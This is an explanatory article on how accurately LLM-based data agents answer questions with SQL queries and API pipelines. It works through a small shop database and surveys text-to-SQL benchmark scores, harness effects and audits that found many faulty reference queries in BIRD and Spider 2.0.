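# How reliably LLM agents turn questions about data into correct SQL queries and API pipelines

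## What has to happen between a question about data and a correct answer?

A data agent is a program that answers questions about stored data. A person types a question in ordinary language, such as "How much revenue have shipped orders brought in?", and the agent finds the relevant data, writes a query, runs it and replies. The agent uses a large language model (LLM) to read the question and write the query. An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to text. Most queries are in SQL, the standard language for getting data out of databases.

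These systems are already in heavy use. Uber's QueryGPT tool handles over 1.2 million interactive queries a month, according to *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's staff use an in-house agent on a data platform that holds 70,000 datasets, according to *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026).

Answering a question about data takes several steps, and a mistake at any of them can make the answer wrong. The steps are easiest to follow on a database small enough to check by hand.

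### Tables, keys, joins and grain

A relational database keeps its data in tables. The example database belongs to a shop and has three of them. The first lists customers:

| customer_id | name |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ana |
| 2 | Ben |

The second lists orders:

| order_id | customer_id | amount |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 100 |
| 102 | 1 | 50 |
| 103 | 2 | 80 |

The third lists shipments. Order 101 went out in two parcels, so it has two rows:

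| shipment_id | order_id |
|---|---|
| 901 | 101 |
| 902 | 101 |
| 903 | 102 |
| 904 | 103 |

Identifiers link the tables. *Constraints*, a chapter in the manual for the PostgreSQL database system, defines a primary key as a column, or group of columns, that uniquely identifies each row, such as order_id in the orders table. A foreign key is a column whose values must match a row in another table, as customer_id in orders matches a row in customers. The schema describes the database's tables, their columns and the links between them. It contains no data, so someone who has seen only the schema knows that orders have amounts, but not what the amounts are or how people entered them.

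A join combines rows of two tables by matching a shared identifier. Joining orders to customers on customer_id produces three rows, each with a name and an amount: Ana 100, Ana 50, Ben 80. An ordinary join drops rows that have no match. In the example in PostgreSQL's *Joins Between Tables*, a weather reading for Hayward is missing from the result because the table of cities has no row for Hayward. An outer join keeps such rows and fills the missing fields with null, SQL's marker for an empty field.

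Aggregation reduces many rows to one figure. PostgreSQL's *Aggregate Functions* lists the usual operations: count, sum, average, maximum and minimum. A query can also aggregate each group separately, so summing amounts by customer returns 150 for Ana and 80 for Ben.

Before adding anything up, the writer of a query needs to know what each row stands for. Database designers call this the grain, a term the data warehousing consultancy Kimball Group applies to fact tables, which record measurements such as sales. Each row of the orders table stands for one order, and each row of the shipments table for one shipment. A join can change the grain without warning. Joining orders to shipments gives four rows, one per shipment, and order 101 appears in two of them with its full amount of 100 each time.

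### Agents, harnesses and API calls

An LLM only produces text, so it cannot open a database on its own. The program around it, called the harness, gives it tools. One harness that Ma and colleagues used offers four tools, which list the contents of a database, run a query, run a Python script, and submit the final answer. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the harness carries out the request and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model submits an answer.

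The loop can take many steps. On a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with known answers) built by Ma and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged about 16 model calls and 9 database queries per question. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 160 model calls on the hardest question.

Some data is not in a database that the agent is allowed to query. Many programs offer an application programming interface, or API, a fixed set of requests that other programs can send. An API call names an operation and supplies its inputs, and the program that receives the call sends back data. For example, a delivery company might offer an operation that takes an order number and returns the shipments for that order. Ma and colleagues note that some benchmarks for customer-service agents expose every data operation through a hand-made API, so the agent never accesses the underlying database directly.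 A pipeline is a sequence of calls, queries or scripts in which the output of one feeds the next.

Early benchmarks set a narrower task. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gave a model a question and a schema and scored the single SQL query it produced. It spelled out abbreviated column names and left out vague questions. The main task in *Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is for agents that explore a database, run code, look at the output and revise until they reach an answer.

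### From the question to 230

The agent first has to work out what the question means. "Revenue" could be the sum of order amounts, or that sum less tax and refunds. "Shipped" could mean that at least one parcel has left, or that the whole order has, and the three tables don't show whether the two parcels for order 101 contained the whole order. The example uses the first meaning of each word, so an order counts as shipped if it has at least one shipment. Real questions are often vaguer. Yu and colleagues give the case of the "most popular" class at a university, which could be the class with the best ratings or the one with the most students. OpenAI's agent asks the user when instructions are unclear. If the user doesn't reply, it applies a default, such as the last seven or 30 days for a question with no dates.

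Next the agent matches the words in the question to things that exist in the data, a step known as grounding. The part of grounding that identifies the tables and columns needed is called schema linking. The shop's database has no column named "revenue" or "shipped", so revenue has to come from the amount column in orders, and the only evidence of shipping is a row in shipments. This is easy with three tables, but Xu and colleagues report that staff at OpenAI spend a lot of time working out how similar tables differ, since some include logged-out users and others do not.

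An agent has to interpret stored values as carefully as column names. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduces BIRD, a benchmark built around this difficulty. In its basketball database, the position "center" is stored as the letter C in a column named pos, so a search for the word "center" would find no players. In another example, salaries are stored as text with "US$" and commas, which a query has to remove before it can compute an average. Li and colleagues report that 70.1% of BIRD's questions require an explanation of what the stored values mean.

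The next step is to decide which tables to join and what each row should represent (the grain). The question is about money from orders, so the query must sum over rows that each represent an order. The shipments table is needed only to check whether an order has shipped, and the customers table isn't needed. Finding the right columns to join on can be difficult. In one of the datasets that Ma and colleagues prepared, the book identifier is called book_id in one database and purchase_id in another, and the values have different prefixes, so a direct match finds nothing.

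An agent will often set out its steps in words, either before it runs anything or alongside the answer. This is its stated plan. For the shop, a correct one is:

> Take each order once. Keep it if the shipments table has at least one row with its order number. Add up the amounts of the orders kept.

The query that carries out this plan is short:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount) AS revenue
FROM orders AS o
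WHERE EXISTS (
    SELECT 1
    FROM shipments AS s
    WHERE s.order_id = o.order_id
);
```

The second line names the orders table and gives it the short name o. The WHERE clause uses EXISTS to keep only the orders for which the inner query finds at least one shipment with the same order_id. The first line then adds up the amounts of those orders. According to PostgreSQL's *Subquery Expressions*, a query with EXISTS resembles a join but produces at most one output row for each outer row, even if several inner rows match. Order 101 therefore counts once, despite its two shipments, and the total is 100 + 50 + 80 = 230.

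An agent using an API would follow the same plan. Its script would request the list of orders, then make one call per order to fetch that order's shipments, keep the orders with at least one shipment, and add up their amounts. That takes four calls and also gives 230. Here the agent's script, rather than the database, matches orders to shipments, so the script has to keep the grain right.

The last steps are to run the query, read the result and report it. If the agent reports only "230", the person who asked cannot tell how it interpreted the question. A better answer is "Shipped orders have brought in 230, counting every order with at least one shipment." OpenAI's agent summarizes its assumptions and steps beside each answer and links to the underlying results, so that users can check them.

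### Errors that stop a query and errors that do not

*Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026), a paper about a system that writes SQL for Oracle databases, describes three possible results of running a query. The database may return an error, no rows, or some rows.

An error that stops the query is the easiest to deal with. If the agent had written "amuont" for "amount", the database would have returned an error message instead of running the query, and the agent could have corrected the spelling and tried again. An empty result is harder to interpret. The query may contain a name that matches nothing in the table, or a date range outside the period the data covers, but sometimes there really are no such records. OpenAI's agent investigates when an intermediate result has zero rows because of a faulty join or filter.

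A silent error is a query or call that runs normally but returns a plausible, wrong answer. If the agent had joined orders to shipments and summed the amounts, it would have got 330 for the shop, with no error message. The database checks a query against the rules of SQL and the schema, but it has no access to the question, so it cannot detect that the query answers a different one.

*TAHOE* (2026), a paper on using text-to-SQL systems' past mistakes to improve them, gives a subtler example: the user wanted every item tied for first place, and the query returned only one row. The paper separates errors that the database rejects from errors in queries that run. Detecting the second kind requires a known correct answer or a person's judgment. Human analysts face the same problem, and Xu and colleagues list many-to-many joins, misplaced filters and unhandled nulls as common mistakes that "can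 silently invalidate results".

### Scoring the answers

To measure how often a system is right, researchers compare its answers with correct ones. For text-to-SQL, the correct answers usually come from reference queries written by the benchmark's creators. For the BIRD benchmark, two annotators independently wrote SQL for each question. Where their queries returned different results, experts reviewed them until everyone agreed.

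The usual score is execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the generated query returns the same result as the reference query. Li and colleagues define it for a benchmark of N questions as

$$\text{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(V_n, \hat{V}_n)$$

where V with subscript n is the result of the reference query for question n, V with a hat is the result of the generated query, and the function 𝟙 equals 1 if the two results are identical and 0 if they are not. A system that matches the reference on 80 of 100 questions has an execution accuracy of 80%. The comparison covers results and ignores wording, because two quite different queries can both be right. For the shop, a query that returned 330 would score 0 and the query above would score 1.

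A query that summed the whole orders table without looking at shipments would also be scored as correct, since every order in the example happens to have shipped. *Seq2SQL* (2017), an early text-to-SQL paper that used execution accuracy, acknowledges this weakness. The score also can't be used directly once a system is answering real users, because nobody has written reference queries for their questions, as *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out.

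An agent may run a dozen queries and scripts on the way to one answer, which leaves no single query to compare. Ma and colleagues therefore check the agent's final reply against a known correct answer, with a separate checking script for each question. They report the outcome as pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct. The estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. If a system makes n attempts at a task and c of them are correct, then for that task

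$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the number of ways to pick k attempts that all failed, divided by the number of ways to pick any k attempts. Suppose an agent tries the shop question five times and gets the correct answer, 230, twice. Its pass@1 is 1 − 3/5, or 40%. Its pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%, and its pass@3 is 90%. The benchmark score is the average over all questions. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the formula assumes the attempts are independent.

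A high pass@k for a large k can make an agent look more reliable than it is. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of k attempts, chosen by someone who already knows the right answer. A person asking about revenue does not know the right answer, so if an agent returns 230 on two attempts and 330 on three, that person cannot tell from the results which figure is correct. Pass@1 is the relevant number for someone who asks once and acts on the reply.

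## How often do current systems get the answer right?

On five widely used benchmarks for text-to-SQL (turning a question into a SQL query), the best systems get from 11% to 97% of the questions right. The table gives a leading score for each benchmark and the average size of its databases.

| Benchmark | Average database | Leading score | System | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider 1.0 | 5 tables, 26 columns | up to 91% | several | 2024 |
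| BIRD (single-model track) | 7 tables, 73 columns | 80.04% | Gemini-SQL2 | June 2026 |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 53 tables, 804 columns | 96.70% | Genloop Sentinel v2 Pro | May 2026 |
| LiveSQLBench (base versions) | about 127 columns | 41.60% | Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenHands harness | March 2026 |
| BEAVER | 102 tables, 869 columns | 11.4% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the ReFoRCE harness | models of late 2025 |

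Most of the database sizes come from a comparison in *BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the last benchmark in the table. Larger databases do not always mean lower scores. Spider 2.0 and BEAVER both average more than 800 columns per database, but the best system on Spider 2.0 gets about one question in thirty wrong, while the best on BEAVER gets about eight in nine wrong.

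### Spider 1.0 and BIRD

Spider 1.0, a 2018 benchmark by Yu and colleagues, has small databases and short reference queries, averaging 22 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). By 2024 the leading systems scored between 85% and 91% on benchmarks of this kind, according to InfoQ's *从AI取数到智能分析* (2026), an engineering team's account in Chinese of building a data agent. Scores that high make it hard to tell newer models apart.

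BIRD has larger and messier databases. Its website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, lists 12,751 pairs of questions and queries over 95 databases, which hold 33.4 gigabytes of data. The benchmark also supplies hints that explain what the data means. One hint is that a certain kind of loan requires the account type to be "owner", so the model should look for the value OWNER in the type column of the account table. In March 2023, ChatGPT scored 39.30% on the test set with the hints and 26.77% without them.

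Scores with hints have since doubled. GPT-4 reached 54.89% in July 2023, and a system built on GPT-4o reached 71.83% a year later. In June 2026 Google's Gemini-SQL2, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, took first place on the single-model track with 80.04%. The Decoder reported scores of about 72.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and about 70.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. Google announced its result without a paper or a public release, so outside researchers could not study where the gain came from. Data engineers and database students scored 92.96% with the same kind of hints, about 13 points above Gemini-SQL2.

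An overall BIRD score averages over questions of very different difficulty. *LuthorSQL* (2026) reports results by difficulty for a model that writes each query in one pass. The model correctly answered 68.03% of the 1,789 questions in BIRD's hidden test set, including 77.24% of the simple questions, 64.86% of the moderate ones and 43.51% of the challenging ones. Simple questions make up just over half of the test and challenging ones 16%, so someone whose questions are mostly hard should expect accuracy well below 68%.

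### Spider 2.0

Spider 2.0 tests systems on the kind of database that companies run. Lei and colleagues drew its 632 original tasks from business uses of data, and the databases come from applications such as Google Analytics and Salesforce. Some databases have more than 3,000 columns, and correct queries are often more than 100 lines long.

The benchmark has three settings, which Lei and colleagues describe on its website. Spider 2.0-Snow has 547 tasks, all on Snowflake, a commercial cloud database. Spider 2.0-Lite also has 547 tasks, of which 214 use Google's BigQuery, 198 use Snowflake and 135 use SQLite, a small database system that stores its data in a single file. Spider 2.0-DBT has 68 tasks in which an agent has to work through a whole code project. The projects use dbt, a tool data teams use to maintain the SQL that builds their tables.

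Early results on Spider 2.0 were poor. GPT-4o, which scored 86.6% on Spider 1.0, solved 10.1% of the tasks. In the original paper, Lei and colleagues reported that o1-preview, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, solved 21.3%.

Scores on Spider 2.0-Snow then rose quickly. GPT-4o had scored 12.98% in Spider-Agent, the harness that Lei and colleagues provide with the benchmark. Native mini, a product of the company Native, led a later version of the leaderboard with 90.31%. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026) reproduces the standings for May 2026, when Genloop Sentinel v2 Pro had 96.70%, Native mini 96.53% and QUVI-3 94.15%.

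The Lite leaderboard changed almost as fast. *AgentSM* (2026) describes a system that led it in January 2026 with a score of only 44.8%. By February, QUVI-3 ranked first in all three settings.

Most systems described in papers score well below the top of the leaderboard. *ProSPy* (June 2026) reports 60.15% on Lite and 60.51% on Snow with Claude Opus 4.5. It beat the published methods it was compared with, but its Snow score is about 36 points below the leaders' scores.

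### LiveSQLBench and BEAVER

The BIRD team built *LiveSQLBench* (2025) with Google Cloud. The team adds new databases and questions over time and keeps part of each release hidden, so that models cannot have seen the answers in training. The benchmark has three versions. Base-Lite has 270 tasks over 18 databases, and Base-Full has 600 tasks over 22 databases. Large has 480 tasks over 18 databases that each have about 1,000 columns in about 54 tables.

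The questions are unambiguous, but answering them takes several steps of reasoning. Each database comes with a knowledge base in which one definition can depend on another, so a model may have to look up three terms to understand one. In the Large version, the business rules can change between releases, so a model that has memorized an old rule will get the answer wrong. About a third of the Base-Lite tasks require changing the database, such as by updating records or creating tables, which the older benchmarks leave out.

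The March 2026 leaderboard covers the 870 tasks in the two base versions. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 41.60% when it worked inside OpenHands, an open-source agent harness, and scored 39.43% when it wrote its SQL directly. The best score is less than half the best score on Spider 2.0, even though the databases are far smaller.

BEAVER has the lowest scores. Chen and colleagues built it from three private data warehouses: one from a university's IT department, one that manages a research laboratory's computers, and one for a residential building's housing software. They collected 254 real queries from one month of logs and reports, and database administrators helped write a question for each. They then had GPT-5.2 draft 8,874 more queries from patterns in the real ones, and experts checked every draft. Scores on the real and synthetic queries were similar.

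One BEAVER question is about "all rooms in the Stata building". The table of rooms stores buildings only as numbers, so a system has to find another table that lists building names, work out that "Stata" means the Ray and Maria Stata Center, and look up its number, 32. The correct query for the full question runs to more than 100 lines and joins tables on columns whose names have nothing in common. BEAVER queries average 5.7 joins, compared with 0.9 in BIRD.

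The best result was 11.4%, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in ReFoRCE, a harness that writes several candidate queries, explores columns and takes a vote. GPT-5.2 scored 10.8% in the same harness. When Chen and colleagues gave the systems the correct tables, joins, columns, stored values and breakdown of the question, accuracy with GPT-5.2 rose to only 30.1%.

Complex queries are part of the difficulty. Averaged over seven models, ReFoRCE correctly answered 32.0% of the simple questions that depend on local knowledge, but only 7.2% of the complex questions that don't. When questions were complex and also depended on local knowledge, it answered 5.4% correctly.

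### Scores for the newest models

Most of these scores are for models that their developers have since replaced. The newest models have some results, but on tests that differ from the official ones.

Sarı's *AIM-Text-to-SQL Benchmark* tested more than 70 models on 759 questions from BIRD. In the November 2026 results, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 87.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 86.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 78.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 65.1%.

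These scores are not comparable with those on the BIRD leaderboard. Each model first had to pick the right database out of 11, and its SQL score counts only the questions where it did. The score also leaves out questions whose reference query a panel of models had judged faulty. As a result, the models were scored on different sets of questions, 506 for Opus 5.5 and 516 for Fable 5.2. The 1.4-point gap between them is small enough to be chance. The two models also ran in different harnesses, and BIRD's public questions may have been in their training data. But they worked without BIRD's hints, which makes the test harder than the official one.

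*FlinkEval* (2026) tested five models on streaming SQL, in which a query runs continuously over data as it arrives. The requests spelled out what was wanted and included the table definitions. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did best, with no statistically detectable difference between them. The four commercial models passed the benchmark's judging procedure on 65% to 80% of requests, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B passed on 35%. The procedure assesses the quality of the SQL, and some queries passed without having run successfully.

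### What the system knows about the database

The systems at the top of Spider 2.0 often have information that other entrants lack. QUVI-3, for example, uses a semantic layer, a maintained set of definitions that specify how to compute business terms such as revenue from the tables. Its developers wrote one for each database. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026), the paper on QUVI-3, acknowledges that the layer contains knowledge about each database that the simpler systems did not have. QUVI-3's score of 94.15% therefore reflects both the model and this preparatory work.

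A system that does well on one set of databases can do much worse on another. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* tested three systems that score between 63% and 73% on Spider 2.0-Snow. On the paper's own benchmark of company data, they scored between 27% and 37%. That benchmark may favour the design of a competing system the paper proposes, but this alone seems unlikely to explain so large a drop. ReFoRCE scored 62.9% on Spider 2.0-Snow with OpenAI's o3 model, but its best score on the BEAVER benchmark was 11.4%, with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

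Readable table and column names account for part of the difference. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 135 SQLite tasks of Spider 2.0-Lite. The model could see the business terms in a semantic layer but could not look up the real table and column names, so it had to guess them. It still got 76.8% of the tasks right, because the real names closely resemble the business terms and may have appeared in its training data. When the researchers replaced every real name with a code such as t_8e107, accuracy fell to 22.2%. Company databases often have names that are just as hard to guess.

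BIRD's hints have a similar effect. When Sarı retested one model, Gemini 3 Flash, with the hints, its accuracy rose from 67.5% to 76.2%.

### The harness around the model

The same model can score very differently depending on the program around it. *ReFoRCE* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 0.00% on Spider 2.0-Snow with a method called DIN-SQL, 2.20% with one called DAIL-SQL and 12.98% in Spider-Agent, which lets the model explore the database before it answers. With the earlier GPT-4, DIN-SQL and DAIL-SQL had scored 55.90% and 57.41% on BIRD. Both prompt the model with worked examples written for small databases, and the examples were little use on large ones. On Spider 2.0-Snow, o1-preview scored 23.58% in Spider-Agent and 31.26% in ReFoRCE.

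Newer models seem to depend less on elaborate harnesses. In *Spider 2.0-AIFunc*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) rewrote Spider 2.0-Snow tasks so that the correct query also calls Snowflake's built-in AI functions, for example to sort product reviews by type of complaint. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.0% in Spider-Agent, which gives the model only a command line, a tool to run queries and a way to finish. It scored 68.6%, 68.5% and 62.2% in three more complex harnesses. The older Claude Sonnet 4 had scored 25.78% in Spider-Agent on the original Snow tasks. The comparison is rough, because the rewriting made the instructions more explicit and removed tasks with unstable answers. But much of the gain probably came from the model, since the harness was nearly the same.

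What the harness shows the model still matters a great deal. Khoeurn and colleagues took the QUVI agent and changed only its tools, keeping the model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and the 197 BigQuery tasks the same. They ran every version three times:

- With no way to look up the real names of tables and columns, the agent got 58.2% right.
- With its usual tool, which translates a structured request into SQL and so reveals the real names, it got 64.8%.
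- With a simple lookup that returned the table and column behind each business term, it got 83.1%.

The translation tool could follow only direct links between tables and could not express every query. The lookup gave the agent the same names but left it to write the SQL itself. Changing the tool therefore made a difference of about 25 points, more than the gap between the strongest and weakest commercial models in many comparisons. All four harnesses that Liu and colleagues compared let the model look at the schema, which may be why their results were so close.

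### What counts as a correct answer

Benchmarks also differ in how strictly they compare results. Spider 2.0-Snow ignores extra columns, so a query that returns both a state and a university's name passes even if the question asked only for the state. Its maintainers also found that many questions have several valid answers, and they have updated the scoring to accept them. According to Liu and colleagues, the maintainers learned of these answers gradually, as teams submitted results. A score from an early version of the test may therefore understate what a system could do.

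Sarı's strictest score requires an exact match. One question asks which state Mercer University is in. Two models answered Georgia but also returned the university's name and city. Two others searched for any institution with "Mercer" in its name, and their results also included a community college in New Jersey. All four scored zero on this measure, although the first two had answered the question.

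The effect on a whole test can be large. Claude Sonnet 5 passed the exact match on 31.1% of its questions. A jury of three other language models accepted another 154 of its answers as equivalent to the reference, which added 22.7 points to its score. No person checked all of the jury's verdicts, so the corrected score is an estimate. Faulty reference queries also shift scores.

Silent errors, where a query runs but returns the wrong result, are common even with strong models. In tests by Liu and colleagues, 99.4% of the queries from Claude Opus 4.6 ran without an error, but 70.3% returned the correct result. The gap was wider for weaker models. For MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model, 96.1% of queries ran and 44.9% were correct.

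### Accuracy inside companies

Companies that use data agents seldom publish how often the answers are right. OpenAI, for example, has not published an accuracy figure for the data agent it launched for customers in September 2026 as part of ChatGPT Work. The product is a version of OpenAI's in-house data agent. Kerner (2026), in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark*, reports that the data platform behind the in-house tool serves more than 3,500 employees and holds over 600 petabytes of data. Arpan Shah, who manages OpenAI's enterprise technology business, told Kerner that an internal benchmark compares the agent's results with those of the company's own data tools.

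Shah also said that everyone at OpenAI can now answer their own data questions, and that a year earlier very few could do so without help. That claim is not evidence of how often the answers are correct.

Uber's 1.2 million queries a month have the same limit as evidence. Heavy use suggests that people find a tool faster or easier than the alternative, such as waiting for an analyst, and that they haven't lost confidence in it. It cannot show that the answers are right, because people who don't notice an error usually have no reason to stop using the tool. Feedback buttons have the same weakness, since users may well rate a wrong total highly because they believe it, or may rate a correct one badly because they dislike it.

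If users learn that an agent handles simple counts well but struggles with revenue, they may stop asking it about revenue. Its average accuracy would then rise even though the agent had not improved. A company can tell whether the agent improved or the questions got easier only by checking a sample of answers against ones it knows to be correct.

The team in InfoQ's account did run such a check. Encouraged by the high scores on Spider, it built its first system in less than a week in 2024. The system indexed about a million tables that employees had used in the previous 30 days. For each question, it retrieved the tables whose descriptions seemed most similar to the question and asked a model to write the SQL in one step.

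On the team's own simplified test, execution accuracy was below 40%. Only 50% to 60% of the queries were valid SQL, so many of the failures would have been obvious to users. The system was also poor at finding the right table, with a mean reciprocal rank of about 56%. This measure scores each question 1 if the right table comes first in the list, a half if second, a third if third, and so on, then averages the scores.

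The team traced the errors to several causes. The warehouse had many nearly identical tables that similarity search could not tell apart. The model had table descriptions but no business rules, so some queries ran but computed the wrong thing. It also used MySQL and PostgreSQL syntax that the company's query engines, Presto and StarRocks, did not accept, and it sometimes invented columns.

The team has since redesigned the system several times. It now asks users to confirm the subject area and the tables before it writes any SQL, and it uses semantic models for complex calculations. According to InfoQ, the original test had just over 50 questions and bore little resemblance to real use, and even after tuning the agent to a high score, the team did not dare give it to business users.

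## How far can the benchmark scores be trusted?

A wrong reference query makes a benchmark reject correct answers and accept answers with the same mistake. Several teams have checked the reference queries in BIRD and Spider 2.0, and all found many errors.

### An audit of the reference queries

Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough check in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. They examined BIRD Mini-Dev, an official selection of 498 distinct examples from BIRD's public development set, and the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries.

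SAR-Agent, an agent the researchers built on OpenAI's o3 model, did the first review. It receives the question, any hint, the reference query and the schema. It then runs a series of small queries against the database, each testing one aspect of the reference query, and reports whether that query is right and whether the question is clear.

For the second review, two of the four researchers independently checked every example that SAR-Agent had flagged, and all four discussed the cases where those two disagreed. In the third stage, they searched the same databases for more examples of the errors they had found. For BIRD, they also added 161 faulty examples that SQL experts at Arcwise AI had already reported.

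Jin and colleagues found errors in 263 of the 498 BIRD examples (52.8%) and 76 of the 121 Spider examples (62.8%; an earlier version of the paper gave 66.1%). They sorted the errors into four kinds. The last two columns give the share of faulty examples with each kind, and they add up to more than 100% because one example can have several errors.

| Kind of error | Example | BIRD | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
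| The query does not match the question | The question asks for weather near a given point. The query gives the latitude first, but Snowflake expects the longitude first. | 29% | 49% |
| The query misreads the data or schema | One event can have several rows in the budget table. The query does not add them up. | 58% | 58% |
| The domain knowledge is wrong | The hint treats "grades 1 through 12" as "K-12", which includes kindergarten. | 11% | 12% |
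| The question is ambiguous | The question asks for the "doctor's diagnosis", and two tables have a diagnosis column. | 30% | 24% |

The most common kind of error is a mistake about what the data contains. In the budget example, the benchmark's own annotators mistook what each row represents. Four of the Spider reference queries have a related fault, in which they fail to remove duplicate rows created by a join or similar operation.

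The error rates use a broad definition that counts an example as faulty if it has any of the four problems. Some of these faults don't lower a system's score. For example, a system that follows the K-12 hint will agree with the reference, because the hint and the reference contain the same mistake. But the researchers may also have missed errors, since they did not check every example that SAR-Agent had passed.

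SAR-Agent helped find faulty benchmark examples but could not have replaced human review. The researchers confirmed 228 (83%) of the 274 BIRD examples it flagged and 70 of the 79 it flagged in Spider. It also caught 138 of Arcwise's 161 faulty examples. Reviews cost an average of $0.44 per BIRD example and $1.11 per Spider example.

Other teams have reported lower fault rates. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a 15-day review of BIRD's development set that corrected 412 of its 1,534 examples, about 27%. Most of these needed corrections only to the SQL. *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (2026) accepted 1,193 of the same examples because three language models agreed on them, which left 341 to examine more closely. That method can miss an error that all three models share. The review began because faulty references were causing valid answers to be marked wrong.

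BIRD's team has since revised the development set. According to BIRD (2025), five PhD researchers and industry engineers reviewed every example, rewrote unclear questions and hints, and corrected faulty queries. Outside researchers cannot audit the benchmark's hidden test set.

### What correction did to the scores

To see how much the faults matter, Jin and colleagues picked 100 random examples from BIRD's development set and corrected 48 of them. They fixed 41 queries, 19 questions and 17 hints, and in six cases added or changed data. They then ran 16 open-source agents from the BIRD leaderboard on the original and corrected versions.

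Twelve agents scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower. CHESS gained the most, rising from 62% to 81% (a relative gain of 31%) and from seventh place to a tie for first. SFT CodeS-15B, a fine-tuned model (one trained further for a specific task), lost the most, falling from 56% to 52% (a relative loss of 7%). On average, each agent gained 16.4 correct answers and lost 8.0.

So the faulty references had mostly lowered scores. In 12 of the questions that CHESS gained, the researchers had corrected only the reference query. In five of these, the annotator had left out the keyword DISTINCT, which tells the database to count each item once, and CHESS had lost the point for correctly including it. CodeS lost two points on the corrected version because it had left out DISTINCT too.

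The order of the agents also changed. OpenSearch-SQL fell from second place to eleventh, and MAC-SQL rose from fourteenth to fifth. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking on the 100 uncorrected examples had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample was representative, but a correlation of only 0.32 with the ranking on the same 100 examples after correction.

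With 100 questions, each is worth one percentage point, so a few questions can move an agent several places, and individual ranks are uncertain in both versions. But a 19-point gain is too large to put down to a few questions. The original ranking placed CHESS well behind Contextual-SQL, which fell from first place to seventh.

Correcting a benchmark can also change how close the systems seem to human performance. Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, fine-tuned the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 and tested it on BIRD Mini-Dev. It scored 91.4% with corrected reference queries and 93.8% when the questions and hints were corrected too. The human score of 92.96% comes from the hidden test set, so it is not strictly comparable. Zhu and colleagues also found errors in 61% of the 2,500 training examples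 they checked, so a model trained on the originals can learn the annotators' mistakes.

### Wrong queries that return the right result

A faulty reference is one way to get a misleading score. Another is coincidence, which can occur even when the reference is correct. Suppose someone asks the shop for all orders above 90, and a system turns this into "at least 100":

```sql
-- Reference query
SELECT order_id FROM orders WHERE amount > 90;

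-- Generated query
SELECT order_id FROM orders WHERE amount >= 100;
```

The shop's three orders are for 100, 50 and 80, so both queries return order 101 and the benchmark counts the generated query as correct. When an order for 95 arrives, only the reference query returns it.

Jin and colleagues found this problem in BIRD's Formula 1 database, which stores lap times as text. Sorted as text, an 11-minute lap comes before a 2-minute lap, because 1 comes before 2. No lap in the relevant races was long enough to expose the error, so a query that sorted the text still returned the correct slowest lap. The researchers added a driver with an 11-minute lap to make such queries fail.

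Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SPOTIT*, describe a tool that searches for such data automatically. Given a reference query and a generated query, SpotIt looks for a database on which they return different results. It limits the search to small databases. Two queries are equivalent up to a bound K if

$$Q_1(D) = Q_2(D) \quad \text{for every database } D \text{ whose tables have at most } K \text{ rows.}$$

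SpotIt starts with a bound of one row per table and treats the values in that row as unknowns. For the shop, the unknown is an amount x. The reference query returns the row if x > 90, and the generated query returns it if x ≥ 100. SpotIt combines these conditions into a logical formula that is true when x meets only one of them. It passes the formula to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, and the solver can return 95. SpotIt then builds the one-row database with that value and runs both queries on it to confirm that the results differ.

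If the solver finds no such value, SpotIt allows two rows, then three, up to five. The generated query keeps its point if SpotIt still finds no difference, if the query uses an SQL feature that SpotIt cannot translate, or if the solver runs out of time. In the BIRD tests, SpotIt could translate 94% to 97% of the pairs and took less than four seconds on average to find a difference.

Klopfenstein and colleagues applied SpotIt to ten systems on 1,533 questions from BIRD's development set. Scores fell by 9.8 to 13.5 points. CSC-32B fell from first place, with 71.32%, to fourth, with 57.82%. When the researchers also tested each system on the databases SpotIt had found for the others, scores fell by up to one more point.

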